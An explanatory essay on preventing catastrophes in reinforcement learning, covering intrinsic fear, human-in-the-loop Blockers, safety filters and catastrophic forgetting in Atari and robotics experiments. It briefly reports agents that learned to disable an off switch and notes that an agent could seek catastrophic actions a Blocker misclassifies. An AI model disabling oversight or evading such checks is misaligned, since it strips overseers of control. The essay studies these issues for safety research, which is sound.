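Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 or more on the loss guarantees nothing. With λ = 40, the bound reaches 1 when the best policy spends one step in 40 in danger.

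The actual loss can be much smaller. A policy that never enters danger earns the same with or without the fear penalty, so $\tilde\pi$ must earn at least as much as the best such policy, however large λ is. In Adventure Seeker, a player who turns back at 0.9 earns only about 0.1 less per move than the highest reward imaginable. A large λ therefore loses little reward when the agent can perform well while staying a safe distance from danger.

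Many tasks don't allow an agent to stay far from danger. A car on an ordinary road is nearly always within a few seconds of a possible collision, so even a car following the best driving policy spends much of its time close to danger. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about methods that remember a single dangerous sight and teach the agent to avoid it. Other vehicles are dangerous, but a car has to interact with them safely rather than simply avoid them.

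The definition of danger is a problem even on the hill in Adventure Seeker. The 2018 paper measures a state's distance from catastrophe by the shortest possible sequence of moves. The game's noise follows a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so an extremely unlikely step could carry the player over the edge from any position. Taken literally, the definition makes every position a danger state, and the theorem then allows a loss of 40 per step. A usable definition would also need a minimum probability of reaching the catastrophe.

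More importantly, the theorem is about reward. It implies that $\tilde\pi$ spends no more time in danger than $\pi^*$, but it does not limit the number of catastrophes, and it compares only optimal policies. The Sisyphean curse arises because a DQN does not stay at its best policy. The theorem shows that caution need not reduce reward much, but evidence that caution lasts must come from the experiments.

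### When the fear model is wrong

The second theorem deals with an imperfect fear model. It uses the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible a type of classifier is by the largest number of points it can split into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines can do this for three points on a sheet of paper but never for four, so their VC dimension is 3.

Suppose the fear model is the one that best fits $N$ labelled states. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average loss compared with using a perfect fear model is at most of the order of

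$$\lambda\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_{\text{plan}}}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{VC}+\ln(1/\delta)}{N} \;+\; \frac{\gamma-\gamma_{\text{plan}}}{1-\gamma_{\text{plan}}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the true discount factor, and $\gamma_{\text{plan}}$ is the discount factor the agent learns with, which may be smaller. If the two are equal, the second term disappears and the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

"Of the order of" hides a large constant. The proof relies on a general result about classifiers, which limits the fear model's error rate to

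$$3200 \cdot \frac{\mathrm{VC}+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

The simplest possible fear model for Cart-Pole is a linear classifier that receives the four numbers describing the cart and the pole. Its VC dimension is 5. For 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3, so an error rate of at most 1% requires 3200 × (5 + 3) / 0.01, or about 2.6 million labelled states. The loss in reward also grows with λ. To keep λ times the error rate below 0.01, the program would need about 1.3 million states with λ = 0.5 and about 100 million with λ = 40.

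For the toy problems, Lipton and colleagues used a network with 128 hidden units, which has about 770 weights in Cart-Pole. If its VC dimension roughly equals its number of weights, the requirement with λ = 40 rises to about 10 billion states. The classifier result also assumes independent examples, but the last few states before a fall are almost identical. Such bounds are usually very pessimistic, and the agents in the experiments learned from far less data. The theorem shows that more data helps, but a developer could not use it to decide when a fear model is good enough.

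The smaller discount factor makes the agent more short-sighted, which limits the harm from a faulty fear model but introduces another error. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma_{\text{plan}} = 0.95$. The first term falls to a fifth of its size, while the second rises from 0 to 0.8. The total falls only if the first term was larger than 1, which is the whole range of rewards. The paper's appendix also concludes that the agent should use the true discount factor when the estimated error is below this level.

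All this ignores distributional shift, which the fear model itself causes by changing the agent's policy. The appendix adds a term for it, which is proportional to λ and to

$$\int \left|\omega_{\text{new}}(s) - \omega_{\text{old}}(s)\right| ds,$$

where $\omega(s)$ describes how much of its time a policy spends in each state. Suppose the old policy spent 90% of its time on the lower part of the hill and 10% near the top, and the new one spends 60% and 40%. The integral is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Multiplying by λ = 40 gives 24, so the guarantee is worthless again.

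Lipton and colleagues argued that the extra term shrinks as training continues, because successive fear models and the policies that result from them become more alike. That is reasonable when training settles down. But in the Sisyphean curse, a policy that seemed settled changes, such as when a player who used to stay below the edge starts always moving right. This change makes the extra term large when the agent most needs a reliable warning.

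### Three Atari games

Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 5 and λ = 0.5 for Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway. In the standard DQN set-up, the agent acts on every fourth frame, so a radius of five moves covers about a third of a second. The agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward than the plain DQNs in all three games.

The gains were largest in Asteroids and Freeway. In Asteroids, the agent steers a ship and scores points by shooting rocks while avoiding collisions with them. In Freeway, it guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when the chicken reaches the other side. Over a few thousand episodes, the plain DQN never scored, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved quickly.

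The Freeway result provides little evidence about forgetting, because a DQN that has never crossed the road has no good policy to forget. Lipton and colleagues credited reward shaping, which gives the agent something to learn from before it scores its first point. That explanation is incomplete, since a penalty for being near traffic should by itself favour staying on the kerb.

In Seaquest, the agent with intrinsic fear earned much more reward than the plain DQN but had about as many catastrophes. Lipton and colleagues suggested that it might have learned to accept catastrophes in exchange for reward. The size of the penalty makes this plausible. Five moves of maximum fear subtract 2.5 points, and the penalty for the lost life brings the total to 3. If shooting a fish earns 1 point after clipping, an agent that shoots four extra fish by staying in a dangerous spot still gains a point overall.

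The choice of catastrophes probably contributed as well. Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe, though the agent starts with three lives and a good player may risk one for a high score. This conflicts with the assumption that the best policy rarely comes near danger. The radius may also have been too short for some deaths. A diver who runs out of oxygen deep underwater needed to head for the surface much earlier than five moves before dying.

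The Seaquest result is a failure at preventing catastrophes, even though the score improved, so a higher reward is not evidence of greater safety. The method penalizes danger, but an agent that maximizes reward will accept the penalty whenever the gain is larger. Raising λ would make this trade less attractive, but by the first theorem it would also weaken the guarantee on reward.

### Fear without a crash

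The fear model learns only from catastrophes that have already happened, so even in Adventure Seeker the agents fell repeatedly before they stopped. Sanchez and colleagues object to methods that require an agent to visit dangerous states, because doing so may damage a real robot.

Sanchez and colleagues instead had the agent learn fear from examples, as children learn from their parents' warnings. A demonstrator, the "parent", supplies a few short sequences of images that lead to danger, and a network with an external memory stores them. While the agent explores, the network compares the agent's three most recent images with the stored sequences. The closer the match, the larger the penalty. The researchers tested this in Sidewalk, a simulated navigation task in which a fatal move ends the episode without negative reward, and the agent learned to avoid such moves and complete the task. When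 they changed the threshold at which the fear response starts, the agent showed a range of behaviours that they compared to anxiety disorders. The method avoids the first crash only if the parent already knows the danger, and the researchers assumed the parent is always right.

Warnings can also come from the human body. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) trained a reward function on measurements of people's pulse, which changes with the body's "fight or flight" response. People become nervous near a cliff edge or when driving fast around a bend, so this signal can appear before any accident. But it depends on people sensing the danger, so it would miss hazards that look harmless.

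Fear models have also been used in robot navigation. *Including “fear” and “curiosity” in RL applied to robot navigation* presents a 2025 method by Hu, Mo, Wu and Huang for autonomous ground vehicles. Their "Feariosity" model combines fear with curiosity to encourage the vehicle to explore as well as to be careful, because fear alone can teach an agent to avoid danger by doing very little.

None of these methods can stop a dangerous action the agent is about to take, because they work through the reward, which only changes the agent's behavior after further training. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues found that even after an ordinary A3C agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

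Shperberg and colleagues instead blocked known mistakes outright. They stored each catastrophic combination of state and action in a table and prevented the agent from repeating it. Entries in the table are permanent, and agents can share them, so a whole fleet of cars could avoid repeating one car's accident. In a toy environment, their agent had fewer catastrophes and earned more reward than ordinary PPO and several methods designed for safety. But a mistake must happen once before the table can block it, and the table is useless when the agent never meets exactly the same state twice, as with a car's camera images. A trained classifier can recognize similar states, but it can also make errors and let the agent repeat a mistake. Shperberg and colleagues therefore suggested using a table for mistakes already made and a classifier for similar ones.

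## How is a human's intervention turned into an automatic blocker?

In January 2017, Abel and colleagues proposed a *protocol program* that sits between an agent and its environment and can block the agent's actions. The program receives a state and a reward from the environment and returns an action, as the agent normally would. Before it responds, it can pass the state to the agent, show the agent's proposed action to a human, and decide which action to send to the environment. The human never touches the agent's code or weights, so the agent can be a black box.

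Researchers usually try many learning algorithms on a hard problem, but most earlier schemes for human advice worked with only one. A protocol program works with any learning algorithm, but it doesn't let the agent ask the human useful questions or let the human adapt the advice to what the agent already knows.

The program can change the action, the reward, the state or any combination of these. It can also connect the agent to a simulator until the human declares the agent ready, and then switch to the real environment. Intrinsic fear does not quite fit this scheme because it needs access to the agent's training. It recalculates its penalty each time the DQN trains on a stored move.

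### A wall in front of the lava

In the grid with the lava pit, suppose the agent stands just left of the lava and chooses to move right. The program sends no action to the environment. It returns the agent's current square and a reward of −200 or lower, and the agent chooses again. To the agent, the edge of the lava is like a wall with a penalty for touching it. The agent gets no sign that a human was involved.

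A Q-learning agent soon stops trying a blocked move. If its values start at zero and each update moves them a tenth of the way to the target, one blocked attempt to move right lowers that action's value to −20, below the value of every other action in that square. The program also stores the blocked state and action together in a table, so it can block the same move later without asking the human. In a small grid, the human can leave after the agent has tried each catastrophic action once.

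This human knows exactly where the lava is. Abel and colleagues also considered a teacher with only approximate knowledge, in the form of estimated Q-values $Q_H$ that are never wrong by more than β:

$$|Q^*(s,a) - Q_H(s,a)| \le \beta.$$

In each state, the program keeps every action whose estimate is within 2β of the highest and removes the rest. This never removes the best action, because the teacher's estimates are off by at most β. Even if the teacher rates the best action β too low and another action β too high, the best action is at most 2β behind.

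An action that the program keeps can be worth at most 4β less than the best action. Suppose β = 2 and the best action is really worth 10. Its estimate is at least 8, so the program removes every action with an estimate below 4. An action with an estimate of 4 may really be worth only 2, which is 8 points, or 4β, below the best.

Abel and colleagues stated the limit of 4β for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only a single choice. An agent that makes the worst permitted choice at every step can lose up to

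$$\frac{4\beta}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 400β when the discount factor is 0.99.

For catastrophes, the limit on a single choice is more useful, and even a poor teacher can meet it. Stepping into the lava is about 200 points worse than the best alternative, so a teacher whose estimates are wrong by up to 49 points would still rule it out. Such a teacher would be useless for choosing between safe moves, which differ by at most about one point. But the result assumes the teacher has an estimate for every action in every state, which is realistic only in small environments.

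### Two tests and a longer list

The first experiment used Catcher, a simplified version of Pong in which the agent receives a few numbers instead of an image. Abel and colleagues added a speed limit for the paddle and a large penalty for exceeding it. For one group of agents, a program checked each proposed action and blocked any that would break the limit. The other group could exceed the limit and incur the penalty. Over 16 trials of 400,000 actions, the unprotected agents' total reward was about five times worse. By the end they had almost caught up, so most of the difference came from early mistakes.

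Blocking makes the environment behave strangely, because an action that should speed up the paddle does nothing. The protected agents still learned well. However, the blocker was a program that read the speed directly and made no mistakes, so the experiment did not test human judgment or a learned classifier.

The second experiment involved no danger. A taxi in a 10 × 10 grid had to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination, and the program blocked any attempt to drop the passenger off elsewhere, with a penalty of only 0.01. This kept the agent from exploring many useless states, which helped Q-learning and helped R-MAX, a model-based method, much more. Counting the policy-gradient agent in Catcher, the same kind of program worked with three quite different algorithms.

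A table of blocked actions does not work for camera images, so in an appendix Abel and colleagues replaced it with a classifier. The program stores every state and action, labelled by whether the human blocked it. Once there are enough examples, the human trains a classifier on some of them and tests it on the others. If it passes, it takes over from the human. Otherwise, the human collects more examples.

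They warned that the human might have to watch for a very long time, but suggested that artificial examples, such as real images with added noise, could help.

### A human in the loop for four and a half hours

Six months later, Saunders and colleagues carried out this plan with real people. HIRL, as they called it, works as follows:

1. A new agent starts learning a game, which runs slowly enough for a human to follow. The human looks at each state and the action the agent proposes.
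2. If the action is catastrophic, the human blocks it and sends a safe action to the game instead. The agent receives a penalty in place of the reward.
3. The program stores every pair of state and action, with a label that records whether the human blocked it.
4. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers pause the game and train the Blocker to predict the labels.
5. They choose the threshold above which the Blocker will block an action.
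6. The Blocker replaces the human, and the agent plays at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Two of the researchers, Saunders and Girish Sastry, oversaw the agent. They didn't have to label anything separately, because each decision to intervene or not was itself a label.

An overseer can also step in earlier than necessary. In the 2017 slides *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, Evans compared this to health and safety rules, which keep people well away from a hazard. A wide margin leaves room for human error and may give the classifier a simpler boundary to learn, but it also forbids some harmless actions.

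### What the Blocker receives and learns

The Blocker is a convolutional neural network, which finds visual patterns by sliding small filters across an image. Its input is a colour image of 105 by 80 pixels, while the A3C agent that plays Pong uses a greyscale image of 42 by 42. The Blocker therefore receives about 14 times as many numbers per frame and can detect details that the agent's input lacks.

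The network also receives the proposed action, which is combined with the image data after the last convolutional layer, so it can score "up" and "down" differently for the same image. A single image shows where things are but not how fast they are moving. Position is usually enough at the edge of a forbidden zone, but a Blocker for a car would also need speed data.

The Pong network is tiny, with two convolutional layers of four filters each, followed by two layers of ten units. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues used four convolutional layers of 16 filters and two layers of 20 units. They also gave catastrophic and safe examples equal total weight in training. If one action in 100 is catastrophic, each catastrophic example counts as much as 99 safe ones. This raises the scores, as the fear model's evenly split batches do.

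For these two games, the researchers also cleaned the labels by hand, reviewing episodes for frames where the trained Blocker disagreed with the label. A disagreement may be the network's mistake, or it may be a labeling error made when a tired overseer reacted too late. This method does not find labeling errors that the network has learned to copy.

The researchers can set the threshold very low at first, so that the Blocker stops almost everything, and raise it gradually until the agent can learn the game. In the 2018 version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues describe choosing the threshold from the catastrophes already collected, aiming to miss none.

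If the Blocker gives every collected catastrophe a score of at least 0.3, any threshold below 0.3 would have caught them all. If the agent can already learn with a threshold of 0.1, there is no reason to raise it. But even a Blocker that catches all 100 test examples could miss 3% of similar catastrophes, because a Blocker with that error rate would pass the test about one time in 20. It could miss far more of the catastrophes that look different from the test examples.

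### What happens instead of the blocked action

When the Blocker stops an action, the agent needs a replacement. Ideally, the Blocker would also learn which replacement the human would choose. Saunders and colleagues used two simpler techniques instead. In *fixed action replacement*, a human decides in advance what to substitute. In *action pruning*, the agent receives a penalty and has to choose again.

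| Game | Agent | What happens to a blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | A3C | The Blocker sends "up" |
| Space Invaders | Double DQN, a variant of the DQN | The Blocker sends the same action without "fire" |
| Road Runner | A3C | The agent chooses again |

Fixed replacement works in Pong because the forbidden zone is at the bottom of the screen, so moving up always leads away from it. In Space Invaders, the catastrophe is a shot at the player's own barriers, so removing the shot and keeping the movement is enough. In Road Runner, no single action is always safe, because the player has to run from a coyote and the safe direction depends on where the coyote is.

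Action pruning can let a dangerous action through. If the Blocker rejected every action, the agent could never move, so the program always allows the action with the lowest danger score, even if that score is high. Pruning also relies on the game waiting while the agent chooses again, whereas a moving car would travel further during every new attempt.

*Look Before You Leap* argues that neither technique works well when actions are continuous, as with a steering angle. There is no short list of actions to rank, and a fixed substitute may be wrong by the time it is needed. Its method uses a learned model of the environment to simulate many sequences of actions, picks the one with the most predicted reward and the least predicted danger, and carries out only the first action before planning again. The agent can start avoiding a danger several steps ahead, but this depends on the model being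 accurate.

Later tests support HIRL's way of handling blocked actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways to deal with unsafe actions: replacing them, changing them to the nearest safe action, and giving the agent only safe actions to choose from. On balancing tasks with a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor drone, all three kept the agent safe, and replacement gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. Penalizing each intervention improved training further. But the safety check in these tests used a model of the physics and never passed an unsafe action. A Blocker has no such guarantee, so the results are little evidence of how reliably it detects unsafe actions.

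The penalty can also vary in size. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) lists methods that make it proportional to the correction, so a slight change to the steering brings a smaller penalty than a full stop. HIRL's decisions are yes-or-no, so they don't provide a correction size by which to scale the penalty.

### One frame of Pong

Evans illustrated the human's part with two moments in Pong. In the first, the agent chooses "down", and the human allows it because the paddle still has room. In the next, the agent chooses "down" again, but the human blocks the move and sends "up" instead.

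Once the Blocker has taken over, the game produces a frame, and the agent, working from a small grey version, proposes "down". The Blocker receives the larger colour version and a code for "down", and returns a score of, say, 0.9. If the threshold is 0.2, the program sends "up" to the game instead. The paddle rises, and the agent receives the next frame along with a penalty for "down". Training then lowers the probability that the agent will choose "down" in similar frames. If the agent had proposed "up", the Blocker would have given the same frame a much lower score, and the program would have left the move and its ordinary reward unchanged.

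Evans's slides also include a graph of the Blocker's scores over one game of about 1,000 frames, arranged by the paddle's distance from the forbidden zone. The human had never let the paddle come closer than 20 on this scale, so the training data had no examples below that. The Blocker mainly had to block "down" just above 20, but not at distances much above 23, where blocking would only hamper the agent.

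Below 20, the Blocker had to extrapolate. It still rejected every "down", although its scores fell as the paddle got closer to the zone. This favors a low threshold, because a detector can become less certain where the danger is greatest. The Blocker also rejected most "up" moves in this region, which is pointless when the replacement is "up" anyway, and the agent would receive a penalty for making the right move.

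### Why the Blocker never retires

The human stops overseeing the agent after a few hours, but the Blocker stays in place permanently. Saunders and colleagues kept it because an agent that explores at random can propose a catastrophic action at any time, and an agent that keeps learning can forget why it avoided one. The Blocker's weights are fixed after training, so nothing the agent learns or forgets can affect them.

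Because the Blocker is frozen, it cannot learn about new dangers. As the agent improves, it reaches states that the human never saw, and the Blocker classifies them using what it learned from the agent's early play. Saunders and colleagues suggested bringing the human back for further periods of oversight when the data begin to shift, but their basic procedure has only one such period.

Some later methods phase the filter out during training, which makes sense if the agent must eventually work without it. Phasing out HIRL's filter would bring back the problem of forgetting. Like HIRL, *Safety Filtering While Training* keeps its filter, and it measures the performance of the agent and filter together.

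*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter can supervise an agent permanently without lowering the best result the agent can safely achieve. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could lead to a state from which safety is no longer guaranteed, and it always substitutes a safe action. Every policy is therefore safe when run through the filter, so no filtered agent can do better than the best safe policy. The filter has nothing to correct in that policy, so a filtered agent can do equally well. This still holds with HIRL's penalty, because the best safe policy never incurs it.

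A Blocker falls short of this ideal because it sometimes stops safe actions, which can rule out the best policy, and may pass dangerous ones. Oh and colleagues used two driving tasks with a simulated robot car to test how much such errors matter. One filter simulated what would happen next and checked that the car could still reach a safe stop. It allowed no violations in five runs per task. The other relied only on a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe, which makes it more like a Blocker. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred under two standard methods without a filter. With either filter, the agents earned at least as much reward as those without one.

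### Moving the Blocker to another agent

The Blocker takes only the game's image and the proposed action as inputs, so researchers can train it while a human watches one agent and then attach it to another with a different architecture or learning algorithm. They often try many versions of an agent, and each would otherwise need its own hours of human oversight. Oh and colleagues similarly conclude that one perfect filter can serve any number of agents, as long as the environment and the definition of failure stay the same.

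A learned Blocker may also fail to transfer if a new agent plays differently and reaches states that the first agent never visited, which is another form of distributional shift. Saunders and colleagues tested transfer only in Pong, where it worked, and where the boundary of the forbidden zone looks much the same whichever agent is playing.

A Blocker can be attached to any agent, but different agents may respond to it differently. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose actions a supervisor can change. In one test, the supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning left the switch alone, while those trained with evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and keep the ones that get the most reward, learned to disable it.

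The difference lies in what each method learns from. In these tests, the Q-learning agent recorded the action that was carried out, so it learned the value of that action and ignored the chance of an override. Evolution strategies learn only from the total reward, which overrides reduce. In HIRL, the agent records the action it proposed, together with the penalty. This effectively makes the Blocker part of the environment, so even a Q-learning agent adapts to it and learns to stop proposing catastrophic actions. But the penalty depends on the Blocker's classification, so an agent can avoid it equally well by finding a catastrophic action that the Blocker classifies as safe.

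## Did blocking prevent catastrophes in Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner?

Blocking prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders but only made them rarer in Road Runner. In each game, the Blocker took over after about 4.5 hours of human oversight.

| Game | Catastrophe | Agent | Catastrophes under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | A3C | None |
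| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own barriers | Double DQN | None |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | A3C | About 1 per 10,000 frames |

In Space Invaders, the overseer saw shots at all the barriers only because the researchers varied where the agent started.

Without oversight, the Road Runner agent died 0.005 times per frame. After an early Blocker failed, Saunders and colleagues retrained it and cut the rate to 0.0001, which means about 1,000 deaths over ten million frames instead of 50,000. This 98% reduction falls short of HIRL's goal of no catastrophes at all, though it would be excellent for most safety measures. Getting below one expected death in ten million frames would require a rate more than a thousand times lower still.

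The absence of catastrophes in Pong is also limited evidence of the Blocker's reliability. A draft of the paper in Evans's slides reports that the Blocker stopped every attempt over ten million frames. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophic action only about once in 100,000 frames, or about 100 times in ten million. A Blocker that missed one attempt in 50 would still have a 13% chance of stopping 100 in a row. The agent made many more attempts early in training, but those closely resembled the examples the Blocker had learned from.

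### A penalty without a block

One of the two alternatives that Saunders and colleagues compared with HIRL was an agent with no oversight, which had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. This shows only that agents don't avoid the chosen catastrophes on their own. Ordinary Pong gives a player no reason to stay away from the bottom of the screen. The other two games do give a reason to avoid the catastrophes, but the agents never became good enough to learn to avoid them.

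The more informative comparison was with an agent that received a penalty for catastrophes. As in HIRL, a human blocked its catastrophic actions at first, but nothing blocked them afterward. In principle, such an agent could cause a few catastrophes and then stop. The penalty exceeded the best total score by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner, so no later reward could make up for a catastrophe. Even so, the agents kept causing catastrophes in all three games, at rates that did not appear to be falling to zero.

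The penalized agents caused far more catastrophes in Space Invaders than in Pong. In the 2018 version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues plotted the catastrophes of the penalized agent and the HIRL agent together. The scale ends at 80 catastrophes over 16 million frames for Pong and at 180,000 over 7 million for Space Invaders. HIRL's count was zero in both games, so the scales reflect the penalized agents. (In the draft in Evans's slides, the Pong figure is in the hundreds.) If the penalized Space Invaders agent came close to the top of its scale, it shot its own barriers about once every 40 frames.

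The penalty in Space Invaders was much weaker. The Double DQN clips every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty for shooting a barrier was no larger than the reward for shooting one alien. The researchers could not make the penalty larger than everything the agent might earn afterwards. Shooting a barrier can also be useful, because a player can cut a slit in it and fire from behind cover, although the agent did not appear to use this tactic. The agent may therefore have kept shooting its barriers because the penalty was so small, much as the agent with intrinsic fear may have accepted lost lives in Seaquest.

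Road Runner had the opposite problem. At random times, the penalized agent got stuck with a policy that made it die quickly and incur huge penalties repeatedly. Saunders and colleagues noted that deep reinforcement learning sometimes handles extreme rewards poorly, so the penalty may have disrupted learning. The abstract of the 2018 version attributes the penalty-only method's failure to forgetting, but the researchers tested that explanation only in Pong.

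In Pong, the penalty worked fairly well, though it didn't eliminate catastrophes. If the published graph is right, the penalized agent had less than a hundredth as many catastrophes as the agent without oversight, and fewer than the HIRL agent had in Road Runner. The choice of game thus affected the number of catastrophes at least as much as the choice of method.

Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that blocking made the games harder to learn, even though it replaces some of the agent's chosen actions with others. They reported that HIRL agents improved faster and earned much more reward than penalized ones. Part of the reward gap probably comes from the penalties themselves, since the reward scale for Space Invaders goes down to −400, although the game never takes points away. In Pong, according to the draft, the two agents mastered the game equally fast, but the HIRL agent finished with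 a slightly lower score because the Blocker stopped some safe moves. Both took longer than an agent playing Pong without a forbidden zone.

### Why did the Pong agent keep trying?

To find out why the penalized agent never stopped causing catastrophes, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the HIRL agent attempted one in Pong. The HIRL agent received the same kind of penalty, so its blocked attempts indicate roughly what it would have done without the Blocker.

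To separate the effects of forgetting from those of A3C's random choices, Saunders et al. made some agents deterministic, so they always took their most probable action, and stopped some from learning by setting the learning rate to zero.

| How the agent chooses | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per game (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Deterministically | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
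| At random | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Deterministically | 0 | 0 (0) |

Learning clearly affects how often the agents attempt catastrophes. When the deterministic agent stopped learning, its attempts fell from about one in 13 games to none, a difference of more than four standard errors. The ordinary agent's attempts fell from one in 83 games to one in 333, which is weaker evidence because the difference is only about two standard errors. Chance alone seems to explain about a quarter of the ordinary agent's attempts.

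Surprisingly, removing the randomness made a learning agent worse. One possible reason is that an agent that chooses at random sometimes tries a bad action while its probability is still fairly low, and the penalty then lowers that probability. A deterministic agent gets no such early correction because it doesn't try the action until it ranks first, and then chooses it every time.

Saunders and colleagues concluded that the results strongly suggest catastrophic forgetting. The results do show that updates to the network cause most of the attempts, but updates can do damage in more than one way. In the Sisyphean curse, the agent forgets a lesson because the examples that taught it have disappeared from the data. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes a much faster process. In a typical set-up, such as a DQN playing Atari games, a handful of updates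 can change the top-ranked action in a large fraction of all states, most likely because the individual updates are noisy. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes the same effect in networks that output a policy directly, as A3C's does, where each training batch can change the network's output for states outside the batch.

The Pong agent might therefore propose "down" at the edge of the zone because of the last few updates, rather than because it has forgotten what it learned earlier. Setting the learning rate to zero would stop the attempts in either case.

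According to the draft, the probability of a catastrophic action stayed close to one in a billion most of the time, but periodically rose until a catastrophe occurred. That looks more like gradual forgetting than random flickering, although it does not rule out flickering. The timing of the freeze also matters, because if the researchers had frozen the network while that probability was 0.3, the agent would have kept attempting catastrophes without learning anything.

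A better test would let the agent keep learning but include old penalized examples in every batch. If the attempts stopped, missing data would be the cause. Saunders and colleagues did not try this. Lipton and colleagues tried something similar with a DQN and it failed, which is slight evidence against the missing-data explanation. Anyone trying to repair the agent would need to know the cause, because the fix for missing data is better memory, while the fix for noisy updates is to make them smaller or more careful. The cause matters less to anyone who relies on a frozen Blocker.

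### Forgetting in newer research

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the view that an agent can forget even when its task never changes. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) defined forgetting to cover both gradual loss and sudden changes. If a network trains on examples generated from its own predictions, it sees nothing new, so any change in its predictions means it has lost something it knew. By this measure, the researchers found forgetting in every kind of deep learning they tested, even when the data came from a fixed source. They describe reinforcement learning as an extreme case because the agent's policy keeps changing the data it learns from.

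They also found that networks often learned fastest with a moderate amount of forgetting. A network has to lose some old predictions to make room for better ones, so developers probably can't remove forgetting from an agent without slowing its learning.

A3C should be especially vulnerable to forgetting because it has no replay buffer. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025) argue in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* that without such a buffer, a single task acts like a series of tasks with no clear boundaries. They changed the function that each unit in the network applies to its input, so that an update for one state has little effect on very different states. When they cut a DQN's buffer from 10,000 experiences to as few as 32 on four small tasks, the modified network still performed well, while the performance of the other networks dropped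 significantly. However, these were average scores, which can be excellent even if the agent causes a catastrophe every hundred games.

In one test from *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm had to do a series of jobs, such as turning a faucet and pressing a button, without tipping over a coffee mug. The job changed every two million steps, but the rule about the mug stayed the same. An agent trained with CPO, a standard method for learning under safety limits, violated the rule more often when it switched from the faucet to the button, and violations rose again when it returned to the button later. The first rise could have been because the button was new, but the second is harder to explain without forgetting, since the agent had already learned that job.

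The researchers could prevent these spikes by subtracting a penalty for violations from the reward and limiting changes to weights that had mattered for earlier jobs. However, the resulting agent succeeded at only 14% of its jobs, compared with 85% for CPO. *SafeAdapt* (2026) also found that agents trained with this kind of weight protection can still lose safe behaviour when they adapt to a new task.

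*SafeAdapt* proposes a stricter solution, which is to calculate a region of weights within which the policy is provably safe on the old task and keep all later training inside it. This would give the agent itself the kind of permanence that HIRL gets from a frozen Blocker. But the calculation has to cover every safety-critical state, and a game played from screen images has far too many states for that. The method currently works only in environments with a limited number of distinct states and actions.

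Another approach is to collect the missing data before changing the policy. Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, note that an agent's value estimates can be very inaccurate in states it rarely visits. An update based on those estimates may make the policy worse in those states and also lead the agent to visit them more often. Their method keeps the main policy fixed while a second policy explores where the update would lead, and changes the main policy only once the value estimates have settled. It matched or outperformed PPO on Atari games and simulated control tasks. It would be a poor fit for preventing catastrophes, though, because the second policy would learn about them by experiencing them.

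Some evidence also favours reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared it with supervised training for teaching new tasks to existing language models and a simulated robot. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting for the same gain on the new task. But the Pong agent had to meet a much harder requirement, since a single relapse counts as a failure.

### One Blocker, several agents

The Pong Blocker learned from human decisions about a single A3C agent. Saunders and colleagues then attached it to A3C agents with different architectures and settings, and to a Double DQN. They also tested it on an A3C agent they had trained to seek catastrophes by rewarding it for entering the forbidden zone in a modified Pong. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe by every agent and did not keep the agents from mastering the game.

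The catastrophe-seeking agent was a demanding test because it started with a strong tendency to move into the zone, so the Blocker had to stop far more attempts than a well-trained agent would make. But the attempts varied little. A Pong paddle moves only up and down, so there is only one way into the zone, and the human had already blocked it about 120 times.

The agent had also learned to enter the zone when no Blocker was present, and it had never received a reward for finding actions that the Blocker would wrongly pass as safe. A tougher test would have trained an agent to find such actions in a game with many routes to a catastrophe.

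### What three games leave out

The overseers in these experiments were Saunders and Sastry, two of the paper's four authors. They had helped choose the catastrophes, knew what to look for, and understood how a wrong label could harm the Blocker, but they still had to correct some of their labels afterwards. The experiments do not show how well the method would work with overseers who are less motivated or who disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. There is little to disagree about when the catastrophe is entering a forbidden zone on a screen, but two safety drivers might well disagree about how close is too close to a cyclist.

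All the catastrophes could also happen near the start of the game, so the human saw plenty of examples within a few hours. In Road Runner, only deaths on the first level counted. But many real dangers appear only after an agent has become skilled enough to reach them. In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders said that in such cases the human has to watch the whole time, unless something can detect new situations.

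Finally, the researchers chose only locally avoidable catastrophes, which leaves out much of what can go wrong even in Atari games. According to Evans's slides, an agent in some of these games must play very well from the start to score points without ever dying, which a beginner cannot do even with someone blocking its worst moves.

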